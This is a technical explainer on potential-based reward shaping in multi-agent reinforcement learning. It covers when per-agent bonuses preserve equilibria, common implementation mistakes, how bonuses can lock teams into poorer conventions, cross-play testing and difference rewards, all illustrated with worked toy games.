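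| Agent 2's bonus | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 6 |
| **5 for the side task, to keep** | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| **Potential of 5 at the side task** | 10 | 6 + 5 − 5 = 6 |

The incentive to shirk disappears, as it would with a potential of 7 or 70, or if both agents had a potential. Agent 2 gets 5 each time it enters the side task and loses 5 each time it leaves, so it cannot gain by going in circles as the cyclist did.

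### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses never change the equilibria, and that any fixed bonus of another form changes the equilibria of *some* game. Devlin and Kudenko had proved only the first part.

The proof of the second part constructs a game to fit the bonus. Player 1 can go from the start to the end directly or take a detour through a third state, and the other players' actions have no effect. A potential-based bonus would add up to the same amount on both routes, since they start and end in the same states. If some other bonus adds up to 4 more on the detour, the proof gives the direct route a reward of half that difference, 2. Player 1 then does better by 2 on the direct route without the bonus, but better by 2 on the detour with it.

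The theorem thus means that for any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some game in which it does harm. But a designer usually has one particular game, and such a bonus may be harmless there. In the work game, a bonus of 3 for the side task is not potential-based, yet both agents still work. A bonus equal to R itself is also harmless, because it doubles every gain and loss and so changes no agent's preferences. Bahrpeyma notes that such rescaling is a standard exception to the single-agent version of the theorem.

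The theorem shows that a bonus that depends only on the states before and after a step must be potential-based to be safe in every game. To use another form, a designer has to know enough about the game to apply the deviation test. The theorem does not show that other bonuses lead to free-riding, because the other players in the proof's game can do nothing, so player 1 has nobody to leave the work to.

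### Discounting and the end of the episode

The γ in the bonus must equal the agent's discount factor. A natural mistake is to give the plain difference, Φ_i(s') − Φ_i(s), to an agent that discounts at 0.99. Suppose the agent enters a side task that raises its potential by 5, and leaves 200 steps later. It gains 5 at once, but the 5 it loses on leaving is multiplied by 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the net bonus is worth about 4.33 at the moment of entry. The agent therefore gains by staying at the side task if its work during those 200 steps would have added less than 4.33 to the discounted team reward.

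The correct formula prevents this by penalizing the agent for staying. The agent gets 4.95 when it enters the side task, then 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 for each step it stays there. Over the 200 steps, these penalties and the penalty for leaving exactly cancel the 4.95.

The potential must also be zero when an episode ends. Forbes and colleagues credit this condition to Grześ (2017), who pointed out that the leftover term γ^TΦ_i(s_T) depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. In the work game, if the side task has a potential of 5 when the episode ends, agent 2 keeps the 5. It then gets 11 for the side task but only 10 for working, so it free-rides as it did with the ordinary bonus.

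This mistake is easy to make when episodes stop at a time limit. A 200-step kitchen episode can end with the cooks in any situation, and that situation needs a potential of zero at the end, even if it had a potential of 5 at step 150. A nonzero final potential c is less safe because it contributes γ^T × c, which still depends on the agent's behavior if the agent can make the episode longer or shorter. Bahrpeyma adds that a potential learned from data will not necessarily be zero at the end of the episode, so the designer has to set it to zero.

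### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise a potential as training goes on, perhaps because a program is still learning it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the bonus is

F_i = γΦ_i(s', t') − Φ_i(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. Each state's potential enters the sum when the agent arrives, and the same number must leave the sum when the agent departs. Suppose agent 2 enters the side task at a potential of 5, and the designer lowers the potential to 0 before it leaves. Under the formula, agent 2 still pays 5 on leaving. If the program looked up the current value instead, agent 2 would pay nothing and keep the 5.

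Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent could settle on a policy while its rewards were still changing, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. They first tested a single agent in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a square. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from it. The agent learned more slowly with either kind of potential than without a bonus, but it found the 41-step route with both. Two agents in a coordination game with random potentials also settled only on equilibria of the original game.

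A designer who fades out a bonus has to pair the weights in the same way. Let w_k be the weight at step k. The obvious formula, w_k[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)], applies one weight to both potentials. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.1 just after agent 2 enters the side task, it gets 5 on entry but pays only 0.5 on leaving. It keeps 4.5, which is above the threshold of 4 at which an agent in the work game starts to shirk. Bahrpeyma gives the safe version as

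γw_{k+1}Φ(s') − w_kΦ(s).

Agent 2 then gets 0.5 when it enters and loses 0.5 when it leaves. None of the methods with a preset schedule in Bahrpeyma's comparison uses this version. A designer can also avoid the problem by changing the weight only between episodes. The bonuses then cancel within each episode if the potential ends at zero.

Many learning programs store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which causes a related problem. Suppose the memory contains a record of agent 2 entering the side task at a potential of 5, and another of it leaving after the potential had fallen to 0. Each bonus was correct at the time, but a learner that combines the two records will overrate the side task by 5 points. Updating only one of the two potentials in a stored bonus creates a similar mismatch within a single record. Bahrpeyma regards this second case as a clear violation of the 2012 theorem's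 conditions.

A program can recalculate both potentials in every record with the current values. The bonuses then have the correct form at any one moment, but they change with each update, and the theorem does not establish how well learning works under those conditions. Bahrpeyma therefore leaves open the case of Müller and Kudenko (2026), who learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model and recalculate the stored bonuses after each update. They cite the 2012 theorem but do not make clear whether they update both potentials. Even if they do, the theorem would not directly cover their method. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem that includes those estimates, not to the original one.

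Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential that can change during training with simulated football teams. The potential comes from a model that compares images with text and scores how closely the current situation matches an instruction, such as one telling the players to attack cooperatively. The potential is zero at the last step. A second model watches a replay of the latest episode and can select a different instruction. Ma and colleagues say that their bonus leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, which follows from the cancellation as long as the instruction stays the same throughout an episode. If the instruction changed mid-episode, the equilibria would be safe only if the bonus used each state's potential as it stood when the team reached that state.

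### Potentials that depend on actions

A potential can score actions as well as states, which may seem more useful because advice is usually about what to do. Forbes and colleagues describe a version by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) in which the bonus is γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a is the current action and a' the next one. The terms cancel as before, but the total is now −Φ(s_0, a_0), which depends on the agent's choice of first action, a_0.

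This can cause good advice to have the opposite effect. Suppose a designer wants agent 2 to work and gives working a potential of 5 and the side task a potential of 0. In a game with a single decision, the bonus for an action is 0 minus its potential. If agent 1 works, agent 2 gets 10 − 5 = 5 for working and 6 − 0 = 6 for the side task, so it chooses the side task. Wiewiora and colleagues avoided this by adding the potential back to the agent's estimate of each action's value. The estimates are then 10 and 6, so the agent works.

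Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé (2015) combined potentials that depend on actions with potentials that change over time. They claimed that their method could convert any advice a designer gives as an ordinary reward into a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The method learns a second value function from the advice and uses it as the potential.

Some algebra shows why this cannot work in general. To reproduce a piece of advice A(s, a), the potential must satisfy

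γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

This rearranges to −Φ(s, a) = A(s, a) − γΦ(s', a'), so −Φ(s, a) is the total discounted advice reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then carries on. The converted bonuses from that point on also add up to −Φ(s, a), so the agent has the same incentives as if the designer had given it the advice reward directly.

Suppose the advice in the work game is a reward of 5 for the side task. The conversion requires a potential of −5 for that action, which gives a bonus of 0 − (−5) = 5. Agent 2 again gets 11 for the side task and 10 for working.

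Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan for the 2022 paper, showed in 2020 and 2022, with a proof and experiments, that the method can change the best policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, the method protects the first action of a trajectory but not the later ones. This fits the algebra if the potential starts at zero for every action, because the first choice then has no effect on the total. Behboudian and colleagues also tried adding the potential back, which restored the guarantee but, as Bahrpeyma reports, removed much of the method's benefit. In the work game, it removes all of the benefit, because adding −5 to 11 gives 6, the value without advice. The alternative from Behboudian and colleagues leaves the reward unchanged and applies the advice directly to the agent's choice of actions, with an influence that fades to zero.

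Forbes and colleagues offer a conversion that does work for tasks that end. The agent receives its original bonus, and the method deducts it later in the same episode, increasing the deduction to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, if the agent receives a bonus of 5, the deduction 20 steps later is 5/0.99^20, or about 6.11. The method must deduct every bonus in full by the end of the episode, and no part of it before the agent receives it. In two small grid environments, this stopped agents from settling on a worse policy to collect exploration bonuses.

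Their proofs concern a single agent, but the result carries over to teams. If agent i's discounted bonuses add up to zero in every possible episode, B_i is zero for every policy, whatever its teammates do. But an agent that sees only the current state cannot tell how much of its earlier bonuses has yet to be subtracted. It may then mistake a subtraction for a penalty on what it is currently doing.

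### Does *MARS-RA* rely on the refuted claim?

The 2015 claim still appears in recent work on teams. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite it in *MARS-RA* to support the statement that potentials can safely express arbitrary rewards. Their method gives each robot in a team a bonus based on how much it seems to contribute.

At each decision, a vision-language model compares the camera views of every pair of robots, in both orders, and estimates which robot contributes more to the team. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score for each robot, and a further formula converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each robot's share is its potential, which is set to zero at the end of the episode. The bonus uses each state's potential as computed when the robot arrived in that state.

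Wang and colleagues use the shares directly as potentials and never convert a reward into a potential, so their method does not depend on the refuted claim. A share depends on the camera views from before the robot chooses its next action. The 2012 theorem, which they also cite, is enough to support the method.

The potential form matters here because the shares add up to 1, so one robot's share can rise only if another's falls. If the robots kept their shares as ordinary bonuses, each might gain by making its teammates look less useful. With the potential form, a robot whose share rises from 0.5 to 0.7 gets 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5, or about 0.19, but raising its share cannot increase its total for the episode. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judging model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, was right in about 70% of comparisons. The judging model's mistakes don't change the equilibria, just as the random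 potentials in the maze did not change the best route.

The robots run on batteries, and one that runs out leaves the task and returns after a random delay. Wang and colleagues define shares only for active robots and skip the comparison when fewer than two are active, which happens in their two-robot task whenever one drops out. They do not specify the potential in these cases. If the program stops giving bonuses to a robot that leaves, the robot's last potential is never subtracted from its reward. That potential can be close to 1, about as much as the reward for completing the task, and the robot can influence when it leaves because its actions drain the battery. Setting an absent robot's potential to zero, and giving it the resulting negative bonus when it leaves, would fix this.

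Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus. With the gap closed, the equilibria would be the same at every weight, but the results after training differed widely. Without the bonus, the robots succeeded in 2%, 6% and 3% of attempts at the three tasks, compared with 52%, 68% and 46% at a weight of 1, and 40%, 51% and 39% at a weight of 5. The guarantee covers only the game's equilibria, so agents may still learn at different speeds or reach different equilibria. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to every potential changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

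## How a bonus fixes a team in a poor convention

A bonus that preserves every equilibrium can still affect which one the agents learn. A team may therefore end up in a worse equilibrium even though the better one still exists and no agent gains by shirking.

### A bonus that matters after its withdrawal

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between A and B. The team reward R is 10 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, like the two walking directions in the ring-shaped kitchen.

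Each agent expects the other to choose A as often as it has so far, and picks the action with the higher expected reward. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play, which Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, describe as choosing the best action against the opponent's whole history of play. Each agent starts by counting one imagined A and one imagined B so that it can form an expectation in round one.

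If an agent expects the other to choose A with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from choosing A and 7(1 − p) from choosing B. A is the better choice when p is above 7/17, or about 0.41. Both agents start at p = 1/2, so both choose A in round one. This raises p, and they choose A from then on.

Now agent 2 gets a bonus of 8 whenever it chooses B. The rewards, with agent 1's first, are:

| Bonus of 8 to agent 2 for B | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
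|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 7, 15 |

Both agents choosing A is still an equilibrium, because agent 2 would get 8 instead of 10 if it switched alone. The deviation test gives ΔR + ΔF_2 = −10 + 8 = −2, so it does not detect a problem. But if p is the probability that agent 1 chooses A, agent 2 can now expect 8p + 15(1 − p) from choosing B. A is therefore its better choice only if p is above 15/17, or about 0.88, and p starts at 1/2.

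| Round | Agent 1's p | Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2's p | Agent 2 chooses | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | B | 2/3 | B | 7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | B | 1/2 | B | 7 |
| 4 | 1/5 | B | 2/5 | B | 7 |

Agent 1 never receives a bonus. It moves to B in round two because it has counted two Bs and one A from its partner. Agent 2 has counted two As and one B, but 2/3 is still well below 15/17. Both choose B from then on.

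The effect of withdrawing the bonus depends on when it happens:

- **After round one.** Agent 2 returns to A in round two, just as agent 1 moves to B, so the team earns 0 again. Each agent has then counted two As and two Bs. At p = 1/2 both choose A, and the team earns 10 in every later round.
- **After round two.** Agent 2 tries A in round three, but agent 1 has counted three Bs and one A and stays with B, so the team earns 0. Each agent has now counted two As and three Bs. That puts p at 0.40, just under 0.41, so both choose B and the team stays at 7.
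- **After round three or later.** Agent 2's own p is already 0.40 or less, so it continues with B and the withdrawal changes nothing.

Giving the bonus for two rounds thus loses the team 3 points in every later round. Any bonus between 4⅓ and 10, not just 8, produces the choices in the table, because agent 2 prefers B in round two when the bonus is above 4⅓, and both agents choosing A remains an equilibrium when it is below 10. A designer who checked only that the good equilibrium survived would approve all of these bonuses.

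These agents know the rewards exactly and never experiment. Learning programs do experiment, which gives a team some chance of leaving a poor convention.

### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in a 1988 book on choosing between equilibria, introduced a measure that reflects the change in the A/B game. In a game with two agents, two actions and two equilibria, the measure for each equilibrium is the product of what each agent would lose if it alone left that equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game, its action is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either action.

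Without the bonus, an agent that leaves the A convention alone loses 10, and one that leaves the B convention alone loses 7. The products of the two agents' losses are 100 for A and 49 for B, so A is risk-dominant. With the bonus, agent 2 loses only 2 by leaving A but 15 by leaving B. The products are now 10 × 2 = 20 for A and 7 × 15 = 105 for B, so B is risk-dominant.

The better convention stops being risk-dominant when the bonus reaches 3, the gap in R between the two conventions, because 10 × 7 then equals 7 × 10. Between 3 and 10, it is still an equilibrium. If both agents get the bonus, 1.5 each is enough to make the better convention lose risk dominance.

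A team without per-agent bonuses cannot have this problem in a game with two agents and two actions each, because the better of two conventions is always risk-dominant when the agents share their whole reward. An agent that leaves either convention alone ends up in one of the same two mismatched outcomes, so it loses more by leaving the better one. Players in the Stag Hunt can prefer the safe but poorer hare only because their rewards are separate, and a bonus for one agent makes a team's rewards separate too.

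Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) connected risk dominance to learning. In its model, players usually choose a best reply to the past play they have seen, but they occasionally experiment or make mistakes, so society sometimes switches from one convention to another. As mistakes become rarer, only some conventions keep a positive probability in the long run. Young called these *stochastically stable*, and in two-by-two games they are essentially the risk-dominant ones. Kandori, Mailath and Rob likewise found in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) that continual random mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that last.

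Some conventions take more mistakes to leave than others. Suppose each agent in the A/B game remembers its partner's last 17 choices. Without the bonus, agents at B need to see at least eight mistaken As before one of them switches, and agents at A need to see at least eleven mistaken Bs. With the bonus, three mistakes by agent 1 are enough to move the team from A to B. Agent 2 then sees 14 As in 17 choices, which is below its threshold of 15/17, so it switches to B and stays there long enough for agent 1 to follow. Returning to A still takes at least eight mistakes.

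If the designer then removes the bonus, A becomes stochastically stable again, which suggests that the team will eventually return to it. The wait may be far longer than any training run. If agents make one mistake in a hundred choices, the probability of eight mistakes in a row is 10^−16. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's 1993 observation that random errors can take an "incredibly long" time to cause a switch, though later work found shorter waits where a team can move through a series of similar states. It also cites Bergin and Lipman's result that a suitable choice of error rates can make any stable state the one that lasts. Stochastic stability therefore helps show which convention is easier to leave, but it only weakly predicts where a particular team will be when training stops.

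The *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium, is the more useful idea for a single training run. If both agents had the bonus of 8, the A/B game would be symmetric, and A's basin would shrink from the 59% of starting beliefs above 7/17 to the 12% above 15/17. Golman and Page note that several standard learning rules have identical basins in symmetric two-by-two games. These rules include fictitious play and replicator dynamics, in which actions spread in proportion to how well they do. But they also construct games with one more action in which replicator dynamics and best-response learning lead to different equilibria from nearly every starting point. In such games, a designer can't tell from the reward table alone which convention a bonus will favor.

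### An experiment with good and bad potentials

If the bonus of 8 were paid as a potential, a later deduction would cancel it by the end of each round. The agents in the A/B game compare total rewards, so the bonus would not affect them. Most learning programs, however, revise their estimates one step at a time, and they react to the 8 before they have learned about the deduction.

Devlin and Kudenko showed the consequences in 2011 with a small game based on one by Craig Boutilier. Agent 1 moves first and chooses between a safe route, worth 9 to the team, and a coordination state. In the coordination state, each agent chooses a or b. The team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they don't.

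The agents learned separately by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. They usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Devlin and Kudenko compared agents with no bonus to agents with a bonus based on one of two potentials, and ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Both potentials gave 5 to the start and 10 to the coordination state. The good potential also gave 15 to the state that follows a match, and the bad one gave 15 to the state that follows a mismatch. Every other state had a potential of 0.

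They also tried bonuses that were not potential-based. Both agents received 5 on entering the start, 10 on entering the coordination state and 30 on entering the mismatch state, with nothing deducted later.

| Bonus | Where the teams ended | R |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Matching 72% of the time, otherwise the safe route | 10 or 9 |
| **Good potential** | Matching 100% of the time | 10 |
| **Bad potential** | Matching 0% of the time, the safe route instead | 9 |
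| **Not potential-based** | Mismatching | −10 |

Adding up the rewards explains the last row. A mismatch brings each agent 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match brings 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe route brings 9, not counting the 5 for the start that every route includes. Both agents received these bonuses, so neither was leaving work to the other, and they worked together to reach a mismatch, which fails the task. If only agent 1 had received the bonuses, it would have earned more from a mismatch (30 against 20), while agent 2 would have earned more from a match (10 against −10).

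The bad potential never led a team to settle on the mismatch it encouraged, which fits the theorem, but it kept every team from the best outcome. Those teams got a reward of 9, slightly less than the average of about 9.7 for teams without a bonus. The loss would have been larger if the safe route had been worth less.

Speed of learning was misleading here. Teams with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, while teams without a bonus needed about 29,000. A designer who judged the potentials by how soon behavior became stable would have preferred the bad one to no bonus. Teams with the good potential learned faster and did better. After 2,000 episodes, they were already more likely to match than teams without a bonus ever became.

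Devlin and Kudenko count the safe route as an equilibrium, but it is one only if agent 2's choice in the coordination state is hard to predict. Agent 1 does better by entering that state if it can match agent 2 more than 95% of the time, since at 95% its expected reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, the same as for playing safe. If agent 2 nearly always chose a, agent 1 could enter, choose a and usually get 10 without agent 2 changing anything. Some of the teams on the safe route may therefore have been stuck because agent 1 had stopped exploring, not because they had reached an equilibrium.

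### Potentials as starting beliefs

The two potentials led to different outcomes because a potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial estimates. Wiewiora proved this for one agent in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), and Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents.

After each step, Q-learning changes the estimate for the action it took by

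α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. Compare two learners. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The other receives no bonus but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). For the first learner, the bonus adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the bracket. For the second, Φ(s') is already inside every estimate for the next state and Φ(s) inside the current one, which adds the same amount. The two brackets are equal at the first step, so both learners change their estimates equally, and the same holds at every later step.

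We can check this with the cook and the onion. The potential is 2 when the cook is empty-handed and 5 when the cook holds an onion, and γ is 0.9. With α = 0.5, the learner with the bonus raises its estimate for picking up the onion from 0 to 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The other learner raises its estimate from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 2) = 3.25. The estimates still differ by 2, the potential of the empty-handed state.

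That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. If the two learners have the same experiences and choose by comparing estimates, they choose each action with the same probability. Devlin later showed that the equivalence no longer holds if the potential changes during training, because an initial estimate can't account for later changes.

Under standard conditions, a lone Q-learner eventually corrects its initial estimates, so a poor potential only slows its learning. In a team, teammates adapt to the choices an agent makes while its estimates are still wrong. By the time the agent has corrected its estimates, its best reply may have changed. The same thing happens in the A/B game, where agent 1 moves to B because of choices that agent 2 made for a bonus.

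In the coordination game, the good potential gives both agents an initial 15-point bias toward matching, and the bad potential gives them the same bias toward mismatching. Agents with the bad potential probably take longer to agree on an action. While they mismatch, agent 1's estimated value of entering the coordination state falls. Once it drops below 9, agent 1 takes the safe route and seldom returns to the coordination state.

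The equivalence also suggests why adding a constant to every potential could affect learning in Müller and Kudenko's work, since it amounts to raising or lowering all the initial estimates. The equivalence is only approximate for neural networks, which don't store a separate estimate for each state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a single agent on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. Even then, the agent's initial estimates affected how easily it could recognize the best actions. Wiewiora had warned that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach its goal.

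Whether a potential helps or hurts a team can depend on details of the game. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the coordination experiment with the safe route worth 5 instead of 9 and with only 500 episodes per run. Teams without a bonus learned to match less than 10% of the time. The good potential raised this considerably, but the bad potential raised it even more. Devlin attributes this to the bad potential also attracting agents to the coordination state, where they get more chances to discover the benefit of matching. At that point, the bonus was too small to make a mismatch look better, since matching brought 10 − 10 = 0 and mismatching about −10 + 5 = −5.

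That arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to the 2011 experiment, where the same potential led to no matching. The value of the safe route probably matters too. When it is worth 5, agent 1 does better by entering if the agents match more than 75% of the time, instead of 95%, so it gives up less easily. The learning settings may also have differed. In the 2013 version, the share of random actions began at 30% and fell by 1% of its current value each episode, and the learning rate was high.

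Devlin also tested a potential that favored the safe route, and those teams always took it. Teams matched more often with either of two randomly changing potentials than with no bonus, even though one of these potentials favored the mismatch. These experiments consistently show that potentials change which outcome a team learns, but they give much less support for predicting the direction of that change from whether the advice is sensible.

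### Agents with built-in preferences

A permanent bonus is much like a preference. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* examined how preferences affect conventions in a simulated orchard, where each of 24 agents got 2 points for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 point for any other. All the agents still gained from an orchard of a single color, but they favored different colors.

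In one long training run, 11 agents preferred red, and groups of five, four and four preferred other colors. At first, each group planted its own color. The blue group then began to plant red, and later the yellow group did too, although a red berry was worth only half as much to them as one of their favorite color. Red became the dominant color even though fewer than half of the agents preferred it.

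A group can also keep a convention that nobody prefers. When all 24 agents preferred red but every episode began with an entirely yellow orchard, they did not establish red or try very hard to, even though a red orchard would have doubled the value of each berry to every agent. The paper reports this outcome in one sentence without figures. It differs slightly from the lock-in of the A/B game because the agents would have had to replant the orchard in every episode.

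A minority with strong preferences could override the majority. Sixteen agents mildly preferred one color (2 points against 1), and the other eight preferred another. The experimenters varied how much the eight gained from their color, and when that reward was very high, the orchard shifted towards it. By analogy, a large enough bonus for a few agents could decide a convention for a whole team. But the orchard's agents had no shared reward, so the eight had no incentive to do what was best for the group.

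Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, study a pair of agents in which one maximizes the team reward and the other maximizes a hidden reward of its own. They prove that for any policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy the second agent's part of an equilibrium. A private reward can therefore hold an agent to any such policy, while its partner earns as much team reward as that policy allows.

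Their example is an Overcooked kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where the tomatoes are further away. Teams that learned from the ordinary reward all settled on onion soup. If one agent had a hidden reward for handling tomatoes, tomato soup would become the better choice for its partner too, even though the team would earn less than with onions. Yu and colleagues trained agents with randomly chosen rewards for events such as picking up an ingredient, to produce partners with many different habits. They then trained another agent to work with all of these partners, and it cooperated better with people than agents trained by earlier methods did. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also uses random reward shaping to create varied partners. To get many conventions, both methods rely on bonuses changing what agents learn to do together,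 which is a hazard when the designer wants only the best convention.

### When a bonus leads to a better convention

The same mechanism can move a group out of a poor equilibrium. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) had two Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each remembering only the previous round. Mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection paid 1. They gave one learner a potential based on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and otherwise defects. Two Pavlov players form an equilibrium in which both nearly always cooperate. The researchers implemented the potential by setting that learner's initial estimates to Pavlov's values, which Wiewiora had proved equivalent.

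The potential mainly prevented bad runs. Over 1,000 runs, the learner's average payoff at the 25th percentile was 1.507 without the potential and 2.253 with it. The middle of the range barely changed, from 2.781 to 2.786, so many pairs learned to cooperate without help. Against a player that always cooperated, the learner with the potential still learned to defect and earn nearly 4, as one would expect if the influence of its initial estimates had worn off. The benefit also depended on the learning rates. If the other player learned too slowly, the learner with the potential stopped cooperating before its partner had started.

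*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households whose software decides when to run their appliances. In the version with the inconvenience setting p at 0.5, if two households both run an appliance at the time they prefer, each has a cost of 1 from congestion. If one moves to another time, its cost is 1.5 because of the inconvenience, and the other's is 0. If both move, each has a cost of 2.5. In a single round, both stay at the preferred time. Over many rounds, they can take turns moving, which gives each an average cost of 0.75, 25% less than if both always stay.

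Perera and colleagues simulated populations of households from 1,000 random starting mixtures of strategies. When the chance of another round, δ, was 0.51, most populations stayed at the preferred time, although taking turns was also an equilibrium. They then added a large bonus for an agent that had given up its best individual choice, if its own cost and the population's were both below average. With this bonus, the populations learned to take turns.

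They say that the bonus leaves the game's pure equilibria, those without random choices, unchanged. Their cost table supports this when δ is above p, as in these simulations. When δ is below p, taking turns is not an equilibrium of the original game, because a household would do better by staying at its preferred time. The bonus still produced turn-taking at very low values of δ, so it created a new equilibrium there. Only the results for δ above p show a bonus affecting which existing equilibrium the households reach.

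A fuller simulation had two households with two appliances each. Even without a bonus, the reward had two equilibria, one of them the best overall. Learners without the bonus tended to end in the worse equilibrium, and adding the bonus led them to the better one more often.

If only some households have the bonus, those without it can gain more than those with it. At low δ, an agent with the bonus is more likely to move away from the preferred time first, which saves its partner the congestion cost. Perera and colleagues call this a form of free-riding. Both households still paid less than when neither had the bonus, so a household benefited from adopting it even if its partner did not. Neither Perera and colleagues nor Babes and colleagues studied a team with a fully shared reward. In both studies, the designers also knew in advance which equilibrium they wanted and could design the bonus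 to favor it.

### Pairing agents from separate training runs

In a large task, a designer often can't list the conventions or say which one a team has learned. A practical test is to train several teams separately, with different random seeds, and then exchange their members. A team's *self-play* score is its return with the partners it trained with. The *cross-play* score of teams x and y averages the two ways of mixing them:

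½[J(x_1, y_2) + J(y_1, x_2)],

where x_1 is the first agent of team x and y_2 the second agent of team y.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap between average self-play and average cross-play scores shows that agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training. Suppose that of ten teams in the A/B game, six learned A and four learned B. Their average self-play score is 8.8. When they exchange partners, an A agent and a B agent earn 0 together, so the average score falls to about 4.3.

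*ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions by arranging such scores in a matrix and counting policies as compatible if they earn a high return together. The paper stresses that returns may still differ greatly between compatible pairs. A poor convention would appear as compatible pairs with lower returns than others. In the example, the matrix has a block of 10s, a block of 7s and zeros everywhere else.

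Teams can have a small gap and still share a poor convention. If a bonus leads all ten teams to B, self-play and cross-play scores are both 7 and the gap is zero. Researchers could find the problem by also training teams without the bonus and pairing agents across the two groups. If some of those teams learned A, their agents would earn 0 with agents from the first group, which would show that the conventions differ. Self-play scores measured by R alone would then show that A is better, since it earns 10 and B earns 7.

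Wolski and colleagues tested whether pairing agents trained from different seeds gives similar results to pairing agents trained by different programs. They used Other-Play, a training method designed to stop agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. They trained 176 policies with 22 versions of the program that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough. Agents from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, so pairing across seeds was a fair substitute for this method in the one environment they tested. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, as the 10s, 7s and 0s do, so an experiment needs enough seeds to include every cluster.

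Mismatched conventions can also come from sources other than training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds a gap between self-play and cross-play among language-model agents too, mostly because they make different assumptions about which convention they share.

Low cross-play scores can also have other causes. The two idle agents in Qu and colleagues' small kitchen earned little together, and you would need a record of what each agent did, not just a table of returns, to tell them from two cooks walking in opposite directions.

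## Paying each agent for its contribution

A potential-based bonus is only as informative as the designer's guess about which states are good. A *difference reward* takes its information from the task itself, by paying each agent what the team would lose without it:

D_i = G(all) − G(without i).

G is the team's result, the same number as R. "Without i" can mean that agent i is absent or that it takes a fixed default action.

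Agent i learns from D_i in place of R, so in the notation r_i = R + F_i the shaping is F_i = −G(without i). In a single joint decision, that term depends on what the teammates do but not on what agent i does. If agent i alone switches, the term stays the same and

ΔD_i = ΔG.

The agent's reward rises and falls with the team's result, by the same amount, so the equilibria are the same as those of the team without bonuses. Agogino and Tumer (2004) point out in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* that this holds for any fixed default.

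In the work game, with the side task as the default, the difference rewards are:

| Difference rewards | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 4, 4 | 6, 0 |
| **Agent 1 does the side task** | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |

When both agents work, each gets a difference reward of 10 − 6 = 4. A lone worker gets 6 − 0 = 6, and an agent at the side task gets 0. The rewards for working, 4 and 6, are also the thresholds a side bonus must exceed before an agent shirks. A bonus of 5 for the side task therefore does the same damage as before. If agent 1 works, agent 2 gets 5 for the side task and only 4 for working. A difference reward doesn't protect against other bonuses that a designer adds to it.

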